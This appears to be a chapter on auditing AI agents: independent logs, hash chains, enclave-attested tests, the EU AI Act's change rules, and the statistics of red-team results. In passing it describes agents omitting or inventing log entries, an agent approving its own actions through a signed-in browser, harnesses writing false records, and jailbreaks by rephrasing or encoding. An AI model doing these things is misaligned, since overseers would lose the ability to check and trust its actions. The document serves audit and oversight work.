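**An auditor needs an independent record of every action the agent takes.** Suppose a developer claims that an agent sends only approved emails, and the auditor has only the agent's own log. If the agent sent an unapproved email without logging it, the claim would be false but the log would look the same, so the log alone can't establish the claim. The auditor needs evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, such as a log written by a gateway that every email must pass through. Comparing the two logs in both directions reveals emails the agent left out and entries for emails that were never sent. Financial auditors use the same technique when they trace payments from a third party's confirmation into a company's books.

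**An approval record has to include the details that determine what the action does.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email and its recipient, but the server records only that Alvarez approved "an email". The server would hold the same record even if Alvarez approved an email to the firm's lawyer and the agent sent it to a journalist. The seven minimum fields for audit records in the AIMS draft include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log could contain all seven and still not show whether the firm's claim is true.

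Zhao doesn't conclude that people should approve actions one at a time. Someone who gets many requests in a row may start to accept whatever the system proposes. Approval of a defined batch is just as easy to check as separate approvals, though neither shows what the person understood.

**An auditable claim needs separate evidence that the log is complete and that no one has altered it.** Suppliers often offer a signed or hash-chained log as proof. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the links that follow. But the chain doesn't reveal actions the agent never logged. Sending copies of the latest hash to an outsider doesn't reveal them either, because that hash is computed from the same incomplete log.

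A hash chain may not protect log entries if one party controls both the log and the software that verifies it. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes this limit in its own system, which screens AI-assisted biological designs. The same administrator controls the log and the verifier, and could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. The administrator could also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining ones would still form a valid chain. An outside party that held the latest hash and the number of entries could detect both changes. The system has a hook for such an outside store, but its developers don't run one.

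A log can score well on integrity and still be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework Zhao builds on, grades the integrity of evidence from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed. A signed log would get the top grade even if it omitted half the agent's actions. The framework separately measures the share of actions recorded, so a buyer should ask for that figure as well. Ojewale (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, proposes a tamper-evident ledger that links technical events to approvals and waivers. This would make it easier to find who authorised a change, but confirming that the ledger is complete would require an independent record to compare it with.

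### Refuting is easier than supporting

An auditor can contradict the email claim by finding one delivered email with no matching grant in a complete log of grants. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation during the month. If the gateway delivered 2,000 emails and the auditor matched 1,999 to grants but couldn't determine whether the last one had a grant, the claim would remain undecidable.

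This asymmetry gives a firm a reason to keep poor records. If the authorization server's log for the days before the email to the press address had disappeared, the verdict in State C would have been "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't settle the matter, but doesn't answer. In a purchase, the supplier should usually bear it, since it decides what to log and how long to keep it. A contract could list the records the supplier has to keep and treat a missing one as a failed item. That wouldn't show that the agent misbehaved, but the supplier would no longer benefit from losing the evidence.

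### A false log with a valid chain

A hash chain is weak evidence that a log is accurate if the software that writes the log also computes the chain. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) studied harnesses, the software that runs an agent, calls tools on the model's behalf and usually writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed it over the false entries.

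The researchers also kept a log outside the harness, covering the harness's traffic with the model and the processes the harness started. They found all 28 falsehoods by comparing the two logs. This test was easy because they knew what was false. For a harder test, they fixed their comparison rules before collecting records from 84 runs with another company's model. They then caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

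Logs can also lose entries when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released and found that in 19 of 28 runs, the records looked complete but were missing rejected replies. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A supplier that builds on one of these frameworks will therefore need to add an independent record to meet Zhao's condition on coverage.

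Careful reading often misses alterations to a record. When researchers changed one part of a record, a panel of people noticed 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones.

### How far the assumptions hold

Zhao's model makes four assumptions, each of which can fail. It assumes that independent writers keep accurate records, that the audited party can't alter those records, that the agent and its team may omit actions but never invent them, and that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

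Whether a log counts as independent depends on whom the reader distrusts. In the email example, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. Both are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, so their logs are enough to catch a faulty agent or a careless engineer. A customer who suspects the whole firm has much less protection, because one senior administrator might be able to change all three logs. That customer would need a record from outside the firm, such as the log from a recipient's mail server. Dai and colleagues did something similar when they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and every copy matched their own log exactly.

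An honestly kept log can also contain false results. In another of their experiments, a program changed failing test results into passes before they reached the model or the harness's record. The outside log of model traffic therefore recorded the false results. A separate log of the processes themselves showed the true outcome in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. An independent record is therefore more useful if it captures the effect of an action, such as a delivered email, than if it captures what the agent reported.

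The assumption that agents never invent actions matters most for "contradicted". In State C, the gateway shows that an email left the agent's account, but the auditor relies on the agent's own entry as evidence that the agent sent it. If a person had used the account and the agent had wrongly logged the email as its own, the claim about the agent could still be true. Few agents would invent evidence against themselves on purpose, but the experiments with aider show that a harness can be made to write entries for things that never happened, and an ordinary software fault could also produce such entries.

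Approvals have a similar weakness. If Alvarez leaves a browser signed in and the agent can control it, the agent may be able to click the approval button on the authorization server's own page. The server would then record a valid grant even though no person approved it.

A claim that Zhao's proofs rule out is still ruled out when these assumptions are relaxed. Relaxing them adds possible histories that could have produced the same records, which makes support harder to justify. The verdicts "supported" and "contradicted" are less secure because both depend on someone's records being accurate.

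The proofs also use a standard of certainty that auditors rarely require. Suppose an auditor obtains a random sample of 200 external emails from their recipients and finds all of them in the agent's log. If the log had omitted 2% of emails at random, the chance of this result would be under 2%. An accountant might reasonably conclude that the log is close to complete. Zhao's rule would still return "undecidable", with some justification, because a sample of 200 could easily miss a single unapproved email. Such evidence fits better with the 2020 definition of a verifiable claim, which concerns how likely a claim is to be true.

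Zhao did not test the method, and the email records are invented rather than produced by an agent. The chapter outlines a test in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole logs, and measure how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long each check takes. Without such a test, nobody knows whether two auditors using the same worksheet would agree.

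### Other common claims

Zhao applies the method to five more claims, including these four.

| Claim | What would settle it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers in the run records for the model, tools and controls, matched to the documented versions | Whether documentation of the model also covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | A match in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
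| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hashes checked against a copy that another party holds, plus a record the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is really tamper-proof, and any event that no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, a repeatable run, and results for each data source beside a trivial method | Whether the result carries over to a new setting |

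The row on evaluation includes a worked example from CatchBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. Part of it tests methods for spotting agents with more permissions than their tasks need, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. A set of rules based on OWASP guidance scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, not much better than the 0.601 scored by flagging every configuration. The rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six sources, and on two sources they did slightly worse than flagging everything. On the source where the rules scored 0.961, a method that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1. The high score there reflects how the data was assembled, so a supplier who quoted it alone would mislead buyers.

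### Applying the elements to credential rotation

The same four elements can turn a checklist item into an auditable claim. Suppose the supplier of a travel-booking agent announces that it meets AISVS item C9.4.3, on rotating agents' credentials. An auditable version of that claim might look like this.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | AISVS v1.0-C9.4.3, with version 2 of the supplier's schedule, dated 1 June 2026: replace each key within 30 days and cancel the old one |
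| Actions and period | Every key the booking agent held for any service it contacted, 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Records and writers | The schedule (the security team), the rotation log (the supplier's credential manager), the log of outgoing connections (a network gateway) and each key's creation and cancellation dates (the outside service that accepts the key) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if any key in scope stayed valid for more than 30 days. Supported if the gateway log is complete, every service supplies its dates and no key exceeded the limit. Otherwise undecidable |

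The version number is essential because C9.4.3 referred to a different requirement as recently as March 2026. It then covered tamper-evident audit logs, and a contributor to the draft, mattijsmoens (2026), proposed new wording for it in *Add cryptographic hash chaining as tamper evidence option for C9.4.3*. After a merging error, the draft briefly had two rows numbered C9.4.3. OWASP locks the folder for each released version, so a claim that cites version 1.0 refers to fixed text.

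The supplier's schedule has to be part of the policy because the item sets no interval. The schedule's date also matters, because a supplier that wrote its schedule in October could choose an interval just longer than the age of its oldest key.

Suppose the rotation log shows that the agent had three keys and that the credential manager replaced each one on time. An auditor with only this log would probably pass the item. But the gateway's records show that the agent contacted four services. The fourth is a payment provider, whose records include a key that an engineer created by hand in January and nobody has cancelled. This key contradicts the claim. Every entry in the rotation log is true, but the log couldn't have included this key because the credential manager didn't issue it.

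If the payment provider kept its key history for only 60 days and the auditor asked for it in October, the dates for July would be missing. The auditor could not then determine whether the claim was true, unless the remaining records showed a violation. The supplier could avoid this by downloading the history every month, but the auditor would then have to trust the supplier's copy or ask the provider to sign it.

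The scope also leaves out old keys the agent might hold for services it didn't contact during those three months, and a thief could still use them. The supplier could protect the buyer better by widening the claim to cover every key the agent holds, but that claim would be harder to verify because the supplier would need a reliable way to find unused keys.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a claim to meet a whole level is supported only if every item in that level is supported. Few suppliers would meet all 191 AISVS requirements, and few would have records that could show whether they met each one, so most suppliers that claimed all 191 would probably have a claim that is contradicted or can't be decided. They could still publish the verdict on each item and name the missing records, starting with the items whose failure would do the most harm.

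## How evidence is recorded and when it expires

An auditor may examine an AI system in January, and a customer may start using it in June. In between, the developer can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools. The audit records may be complete and accurate but describe a version that is no longer in use. The customer therefore needs to know whether the evidence still applies to the running system.

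### When two systems count as the same

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, examines this problem under the EU AI Act. In one example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

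Ferrario proposes three tests for whether two systems count as the same for regulatory purposes. The systems must have the same intended purpose, the same "trustworthiness profile" (what the provider promises about qualities such as accuracy and fairness, and how it measures them) and the same current results on those measures. The tests can compare two products, or one product at two dates. The hospital's system would fail because the new constraints and explanations change its profile, unless the provider had planned for them in the original assessment.

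| Test | What the audit file should contain | Where the information belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Same intended purpose | Purpose, conditions of use, target population, excluded uses, and assumptions about matters such as sensors and human oversight | Technical documentation and instructions for use |
| Same trustworthiness profile | Qualities claimed, measures, test data and procedures, acceptance limits, the rule for combining results, and known limitations | Technical documentation and risk-management file |
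| Same level at the time of comparison | Current results, monitoring frequency, warning signs, past incidents and version identifiers | Monitoring records and change logs |

If the systems match, the file should also list which evidence carries over, how long it stays valid and what triggers a new check. If they don't, the file should state which test failed and what further assessment is needed.

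These tests are a proposal. The Act has no rule for deciding whether two stand-alone high-risk systems are the same. If a reseller sold a hiring tool under another name and one version discriminated against applicants, the authorities would have to decide whether an order to fix that version also covered the other.

The third test is the hardest to apply. Ferrario wants providers to combine their results into one score, so that a small dip in accuracy doesn't trigger a costly reassessment. But in a combined score, better accuracy can make up for worse safety, which the all-or-nothing rule is meant to prevent. Providers would choose the weights themselves, though they would have to declare and justify them.

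Two versions of a system can also have equal scores but give very different answers. If each answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, they can disagree on as many as 200 if their mistakes are on different questions. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, warn that users learn from experience when to trust a system, and that an update can make that experience misleading even if the law permits the update without reassessment. They suggest telling users only about changes above a set threshold, since a notice about every update would overwhelm users.

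deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, takes a much stricter approach. A claim covers one frozen configuration, including the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, and a hash identifies it. Any change produces a different configuration, to which the old claim doesn't apply. This rule needs no judgement, but correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would be enough to invalidate the evidence.

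### Substantial modification

The AI Act's rule lies between these approaches. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market or into use that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose. Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new one that needs a new assessment, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

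Providers can therefore avoid some repeat assessments by planning changes in advance. If the provider of a hiring tool documents beforehand that it will retrain the model every month on new applications, and assesses the effects, the monthly versions don't need new assessments. If the provider later uses the tool to decide which employees to dismiss, the exemption doesn't cover that change of purpose.

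This gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly. A plan to "improve the model from time to time" should not be enough, because nobody could tell which updates it excludes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter approach for medical devices. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the FDA can authorise a change control plan together with a device, and later updates need no new submission if they follow the plan's procedure and meet its acceptance criteria. The paper suggests that the criteria for a retrained model could include an upper limit on its failure rate.

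Some changes have no clear starting point. An agent that stores memories of its work may behave differently after six months even if nobody has updated it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) asks whether a provider can "foresee" this drift if it knows the drift's limits but not its direction. The European Commission had not addressed the question when the paper appeared in April.

Customers can also take on new duties, because under Article 25 a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. In Ferrario's example, the hospital could become legally responsible for the triage system because the hospital's engineers changed it.

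Providers have to document relevant changes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this duty into questions, such as how the provider distinguishes relevant changes from minor ones and whether a relevant change is substantial. The answers should include dates, reasons and the person responsible. An auditor will probably learn most from the changes the provider judged not substantial, since those never led to an outside check.

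### Evidence that software can read

An auditor can compare versions only if the records identify each version. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) says that most teams write compliance reports by hand, separately from the code that trains the model. By the time an auditor asks for proof, the evidence may be six months old. The paper proposes that training and testing software should write the evidence as it runs.

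The proposal uses the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format developed by NIST. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, already requires it. OSCAL has standard structures for lists of requirements, selections from those lists, descriptions of how a product meets them, assessment plans, assessment results and repair plans. Software can therefore compare January's results with June's without a person searching through two reports.

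A compliance officer writes a policy file that defines each check. The developer adds a few lines to the training script, and the software then calculates each measure, compares it with the limit and records whether the system met the requirement. If the system didn't, the software opens a repair item. The software also stores hashes of the data and model, a list of software components and details of the computer to tie the results to a particular version.

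OSCAL was designed for security, so Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties for AI.

| What the properties record | The 16 properties |
|---|---|
| The test and its pass mark | Measure; comparison (such as "at least"); threshold; whether the target is a dataset, model or system |
| When and how to check | Stage of the system's life; automated or manual method; single run or continuing period |
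| The consequences of failure | Severity; whether to log the failure, issue a warning or stop the process |
| Links to the organisation's decisions | The risk; its treatment; the policy; the objective |
| Reasons for the limit | Justification for the threshold; criterion for accepting the remaining risk; record of consultation |

The reasons are especially useful to an outsider. In one of their files, the gender check requires a ratio of at least 0.8 and cites the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline on employment discrimination, so a reader can ask whether that rule suits a European lender.

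The researchers tried the method on a credit-scoring model, using a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. Before training, the data passed the checks on class balance and gender but failed the age check because its ratio was 0.286 and the minimum was 0.50. After they adjusted the data for gender, the model was 79.5% accurate and its approval rates for men and women differed by 1.2 percentage points. The policy had no check on age after training, and the researchers acknowledge that the age disparity remained.

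The gender result before training is less clear. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes, but the rates it reports for women and men (35.16% and 27.68%) give 0.787, which fails. Treating the opposite outcome as favourable would give about 0.90, which passes. None of the 16 properties records which outcome counts as favourable, so two programs could read the same policy file and produce different pass/fail results.

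The second trial used a downloaded model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software produced 37 results, broken down by patients' age and gender, without changes to the model's code. This shows the method can work with a model someone else trained. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't report the values or whether they passed, so the trial isn't evidence that the model is accurate.

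Both trials produced files that matched NIST's official structure, but a correctly structured file can contain mistakes. For example, the paper places the medical system under Annex III of the AI Act, although the Act covers AI in medical devices through Annex I, and a format check would accept either annex. The trials didn't include an outside auditor or a language model, and the lead researcher founded the company that develops the software. The developer also runs the program that writes the evidence, so a buyer who distrusts the developer has little more reason to trust the file.

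### Tests inside protected hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address that distrust by running the test where the developer can't interfere. They use a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory. Even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The hardware holds a secret key from its maker and uses it to sign statements about the software it is running.

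1. The auditor and regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and signs a statement identifying both.
3. The developer and auditor verify the statement, then upload the model and the test in encrypted form. Neither sees the other's files.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, code and data.
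5. The enclave publishes the record in a public log.
6. When a customer uses the model, another enclave compares its hash with the log and refuses to run a model that doesn't match. The customer receives a signed record with each answer.

The last step gives customers evidence that the model they are using is the one that was tested, which few certificates provide even on the day they are issued.

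The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on a small open model, Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar computer without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. The paper gives the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but that is the figure for the computer without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% uncompressed.

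Newer hardware has removed much of this overhead. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a GPU enclave that hid the model from the evaluators and their questions from Google. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra computing at under 5%, citing Nvidia rather than its own measurements. Legal agreements and code reviews now take more effort than the computing.

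Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the hardware maker. If the maker's keys leak, or someone breaks into the chip, a forged record could look genuine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But each additional enclave is another place from which the model or the questions could leak.

The Google pilot required more trust than the design is meant to require. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the signed statement. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI, one of the evaluating organisations, knew this and accepted it.

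Even with perfect hardware, a signature proves only that a particular test ran on a particular model and produced a particular score. The enclave would sign the result whether the test was ten easy questions or a difficult set written by experts. Keeping the questions secret improves the test because the developer can't train the model on them, but someone still has to judge whether the questions cover the harms that matter.

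The hash in the signed record may also cover only the model, although an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools too. A supplier could give a tested model access to a bank account without changing the model's hash. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* proposes a signed record showing that a named safety filter ran before the agent produced each response. Such a record would expose a supplier that advertised a filter and switched it off, but wouldn't show that the filter caught anything.

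### What online compliance checkers record

Many small companies can't afford an audit, so some turn to free online tools that offer to assess an AI system against the AI Act. The most popular tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, September 2026) was the first systematic study of these tools.

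The researchers found 45 tools by searching as a software developer might, and selected 12 that were public, popular, based on the final text of the Act and able to perform an assessment. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material such as model documentation. The researchers wrote six scenarios, including a CV-screening system, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, ran each through the eight questionnaires, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. They also examined which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 tools covered.

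Ten of the 12 tools covered prohibited practices and the classification of high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of the main technical duties for those systems, such as data governance, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the European Commission's own, covered those duties. A company could therefore learn that its system is high-risk without learning much about what it has to do.

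The tools also gave conflicting results. TÜV Risk Navigator classified any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, while TRAIL's checker used the narrower and legally relevant question of whether police would use it in public places. Given the same prompt, one chatbot classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer after the user objected.

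None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution is justified, because the law depends on details the tool doesn't have, but the reports rarely identified which details were missing. Tao and colleagues conclude that no type of tool provides a complete compliance assessment on its own, and recommend using the tools only for initial orientation. The researchers didn't establish the correct legal answer for every report, so the study gives better evidence about which topics the reports missed than about how often they were wrong.

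A checker's report mostly records what somebody typed into a form. If a supplier presents one as evidence, the buyer should ask for the answers behind it, the date it was produced and the version of the tool. The report can go out of date even if the product stays the same. One saved in early 2026 might give a deadline for high-risk systems that lawmakers have since postponed.

### Keeping a claim current

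A scheme can end a claim on a fixed date, when the product changes, or when monitoring detects a problem.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Anyone can check the date | The supplier can replace the model the day after the audit |
| Retest after a change | The result applies to the version in use | It misses new kinds of attack or user, and each retest is another chance to pass by luck |
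| Continuous monitoring | It can detect problems that no update caused | People may suffer harm before the alarm, and small declines are hard to detect |

deVadoss recommends all three together. The supplier declares a maximum failure rate, the situations it covers and an expiry date, and withdraws the claim early if the configuration changes or monitoring raises an alarm. deVadoss contrasts this with the AI Act, which he describes as having no expiry. That is true of a provider's self-declaration, but certificates from notified bodies do expire.

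deVadoss's simulations give a sense of what monitoring can do, although they used invented data and no real AI system. When a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after 55 tasks on average. When the rate rose to only 8%, the monitor noticed within 1,000 tasks in just 45% of the runs. A supplier can therefore monitor its system continuously and still miss a fourfold increase in failures.

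Repeated testing gives unacceptable versions of a system more chances to pass. In another simulation, systems went through 24 rounds of assessment, and some versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit, which counted as unacceptable. With the same test in every round, at least one unacceptable version passed in 23% of the sequences. Making the test twice as strict each time cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. A scheme with frequent retests therefore has to accept some false passes or use larger tests.

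Tests that take less work would help. *Cove* observes that existing enclave methods need a custom protocol for each kind of audit and require trust to be established again for every new configuration. It proposes building audits from steps that parties can combine. A LessWrong post, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, suggests running an open-source language model in an enclave to repeatedly check an AI company's practices.

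### A yearly certificate and a new model every six weeks

Suppose an auditor tests a customer-service agent on 1 January and issues a certificate valid for 52 weeks. The supplier replaces the model every six weeks, so customers use nine versions during the year.

| When the agent is tested | Versions tested | Weeks in which customers use a version that has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in January | 1 of 9 | 6 of 52 |
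| Every 13 weeks | 4 of 9 | 18 of 52 |
| Before each release | 9 of 9 | 52 of 52 |

With a single test, the certificate is valid all year, but the evidence matches the product for only 12% of the year. Quarterly tests, the minimum under AIUC-1, raise this to about 35%. Five versions are still never tested, because the supplier replaces them before the next test is due. The table assumes that every tested version passes.

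Testing before each release means that no version goes untested, but some bad versions will still pass. If three of the nine versions are unacceptable and the test wrongly passes such a version 5% of the time, there is a 14% chance that at least one reaches customers. With a yearly test, all three would reach customers unless one of them happened to be the version tested in January. The supplier mustn't be able to keep resubmitting a failed version, because with a fresh set of questions and a 5% chance each time, a bad version would be more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts.

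A full audit every six weeks would be too expensive for most suppliers. A reasonable compromise is a full audit once a year and a shorter test before each release, with questions the supplier hasn't seen and a pass mark fixed in January. The yearly audit would cover what changes slowly, such as staff responsibilities and access controls. The short test would cover what a new model can easily change, such as whether the agent leaks data or obeys instructions hidden in an email. Any release that adds a tool or a new use would need a larger review, since the January questions wouldn't cover it.

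Monitoring may then detect problems the short test missed. The supplier also needs a fallback after an alarm, and deVadoss points out that stopping a system has costs too. If the agent fails on 20% of tasks and human staff fail on 1%, switching to staff avoids 19 failures per 100 tasks. The switch is worthwhile only if using staff for those tasks costs less than the harm from the avoided failures. Returning to the last version that passed is usually cheaper, unless the supplier replaced that version to fix a security flaw.

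Security fixes also need an exception to the rule on testing before release, because a delay could leave customers exposed. The supplier could release the fix at once and run the short test within, say, five days. Until the new version passes, the public register should list it as untested, with the date of the last version that passed.

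## What a passed item shows about an AI system's behaviour

An auditor can honestly check every item on a list without learning much about how an AI agent behaves, because many items don't concern its behaviour. An item may require a document to exist, people to follow a process, or someone to measure the agent's behaviour and get an acceptable result.

| Kind of item | Example | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
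|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The supplier has a written policy on harmful outputs | The policy existed on the day of the audit | Whether anyone follows it |
| Process | Staff test each release for harmful outputs | Staff ran the tests on the releases the auditor sampled | Whether the tests were any good and what they found |
| Behaviour | The agent produces harmful output in under 0.1% of trials on a named test | The tested version met the limit on that test | Rare failures, different users and later versions |

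Document and process items still matter, because a company with no policy on harmful outputs probably doesn't test for them, and one that keeps no incident records is unlikely to notice a fault. But a supplier could pass every document and process item with an agent that often leaks data. A buyer can sort a checklist into document, process and measurement items in an afternoon, and has reason to be wary if only a few items measure the system's behaviour.

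Some behaviour items are much easier to test than others. The payment service in the earlier example has to hold every request above £500, and a tester can check this with £501 and a few other amounts, because ordinary software applies the same comparison every time. A language model may refuse a harmful request and then comply when the user rephrases it, or even repeats it word for word. Evidence about a model's behaviour, such as the results of AIUC-1's simulated attacks, is therefore statistical.

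### Five thousand clean trials

Suppose an auditor gives an agent 5,000 simulated tasks and sees no failures. If the agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^5,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.06%.

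The same shortcut gives an upper bound of about 3/n for any large number of clean trials, n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

At a failure rate of 0.06%, an agent that takes a million actions a month could fail 600 times. This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero.

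| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a month still possible at a million actions | Chance of a clean test if the agent fails once in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | Under 0.1% |

An agent that fails once in 10,000 actions would cause about 100 failures a month, but more often than not it would still complete 5,000 trials without failing. To lower the upper bound to one failure a month, the auditor would need three million clean trials. For a target of one failure in a billion runs, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of about three billion clean trials. The paper also describes how to reduce that number by proving that a program works on most inputs and sampling only the rest. If a proof covered 99% of real use,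 30 million clean runs on the remaining 1% would be enough. This method suits the ordinary software around a model better than the model itself.

Kaur argues that these tests provide useful evidence. If a kind of harm occurs in 1% of responses, 299 clean trials keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%, and seven of the eight widely used test suites Kaur examined are at least that long. If the harm occurs in one response in 1,000, meeting the same 5% standard requires 2,995 clean trials, and none of the eight suites is long enough. A clean result on a standard test is therefore good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones, which matter most for some harms.

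A pass rule can account for the uncertainty left by a limited number of trials. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose results vary from run to run, passes an agent only if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies at or above the required rate. The agent fails if the whole interval lies below that rate, and otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". With a required rate of 99.9%, 2,000 trials without a failure would be inconclusive because the failure rate could still be 0.15%, which is above the 0.1% allowed. Most checklists have no "inconclusive" verdict, so an auditor with too few trials has to choose between pass and fail.

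### Tests that differ from real use

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version tends to handle the others. Suppose each template produced 25 of the 5,000 prompts, and results from the same template had a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,470 independent trials. The ceiling then rises to roughly 2,000 failures a month.

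Developers don't always publish enough for a reader to make this correction. Kaur's example is Claude 2, an early model from Anthropic. The company reported that four of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users are affected by individual responses, so the relevant figure is how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, and nobody outside the company can work that out.

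More seriously, the bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. If the test represents 90% of what customers ask for, the bound for that 90% is 540 failures a month. The other 100,000 actions could fail at any rate, and a 1% rate would add 1,000 failures. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some of that difference is deliberate, because the test sets imitate attackers. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

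Publishing a test makes it less informative, because a model may learn to refuse the published phrasings without becoming safer in general. Attackers have got past such refusals by rephrasing a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some tests private, and that developers report results for unfamiliar kinds of attack alongside those for familiar ones.

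Attackers also make the average failure rate less relevant, because they search for a prompt that works and then reuse it. Even an attacker with no skill can succeed by trying many times. If each attempt has a 0.06% chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

Testers can also search for weaknesses. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. Running 520 fixed prompts without a harmful response reduces the odds by only 23% if "unsafe" means one harmful response in 1,000 and "acceptable" means half that. The calculation for the expert campaign requires knowing the 90% and 10% figures. To estimate the 90% figure, testers have to run the campaign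 on a model they know to be unsafe, and almost no developer publishes the result. A campaign of 100 linked prompts also counts as one trial, since each prompt depends on the last.

For a dangerous task with several steps, a record with no successes is compatible with very different risks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluation in which an agent is started at each of four steps and fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays within 1% for at least 169 attempts at individual steps, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. An item that requires "no successes in 40 trials" should therefore also specify how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

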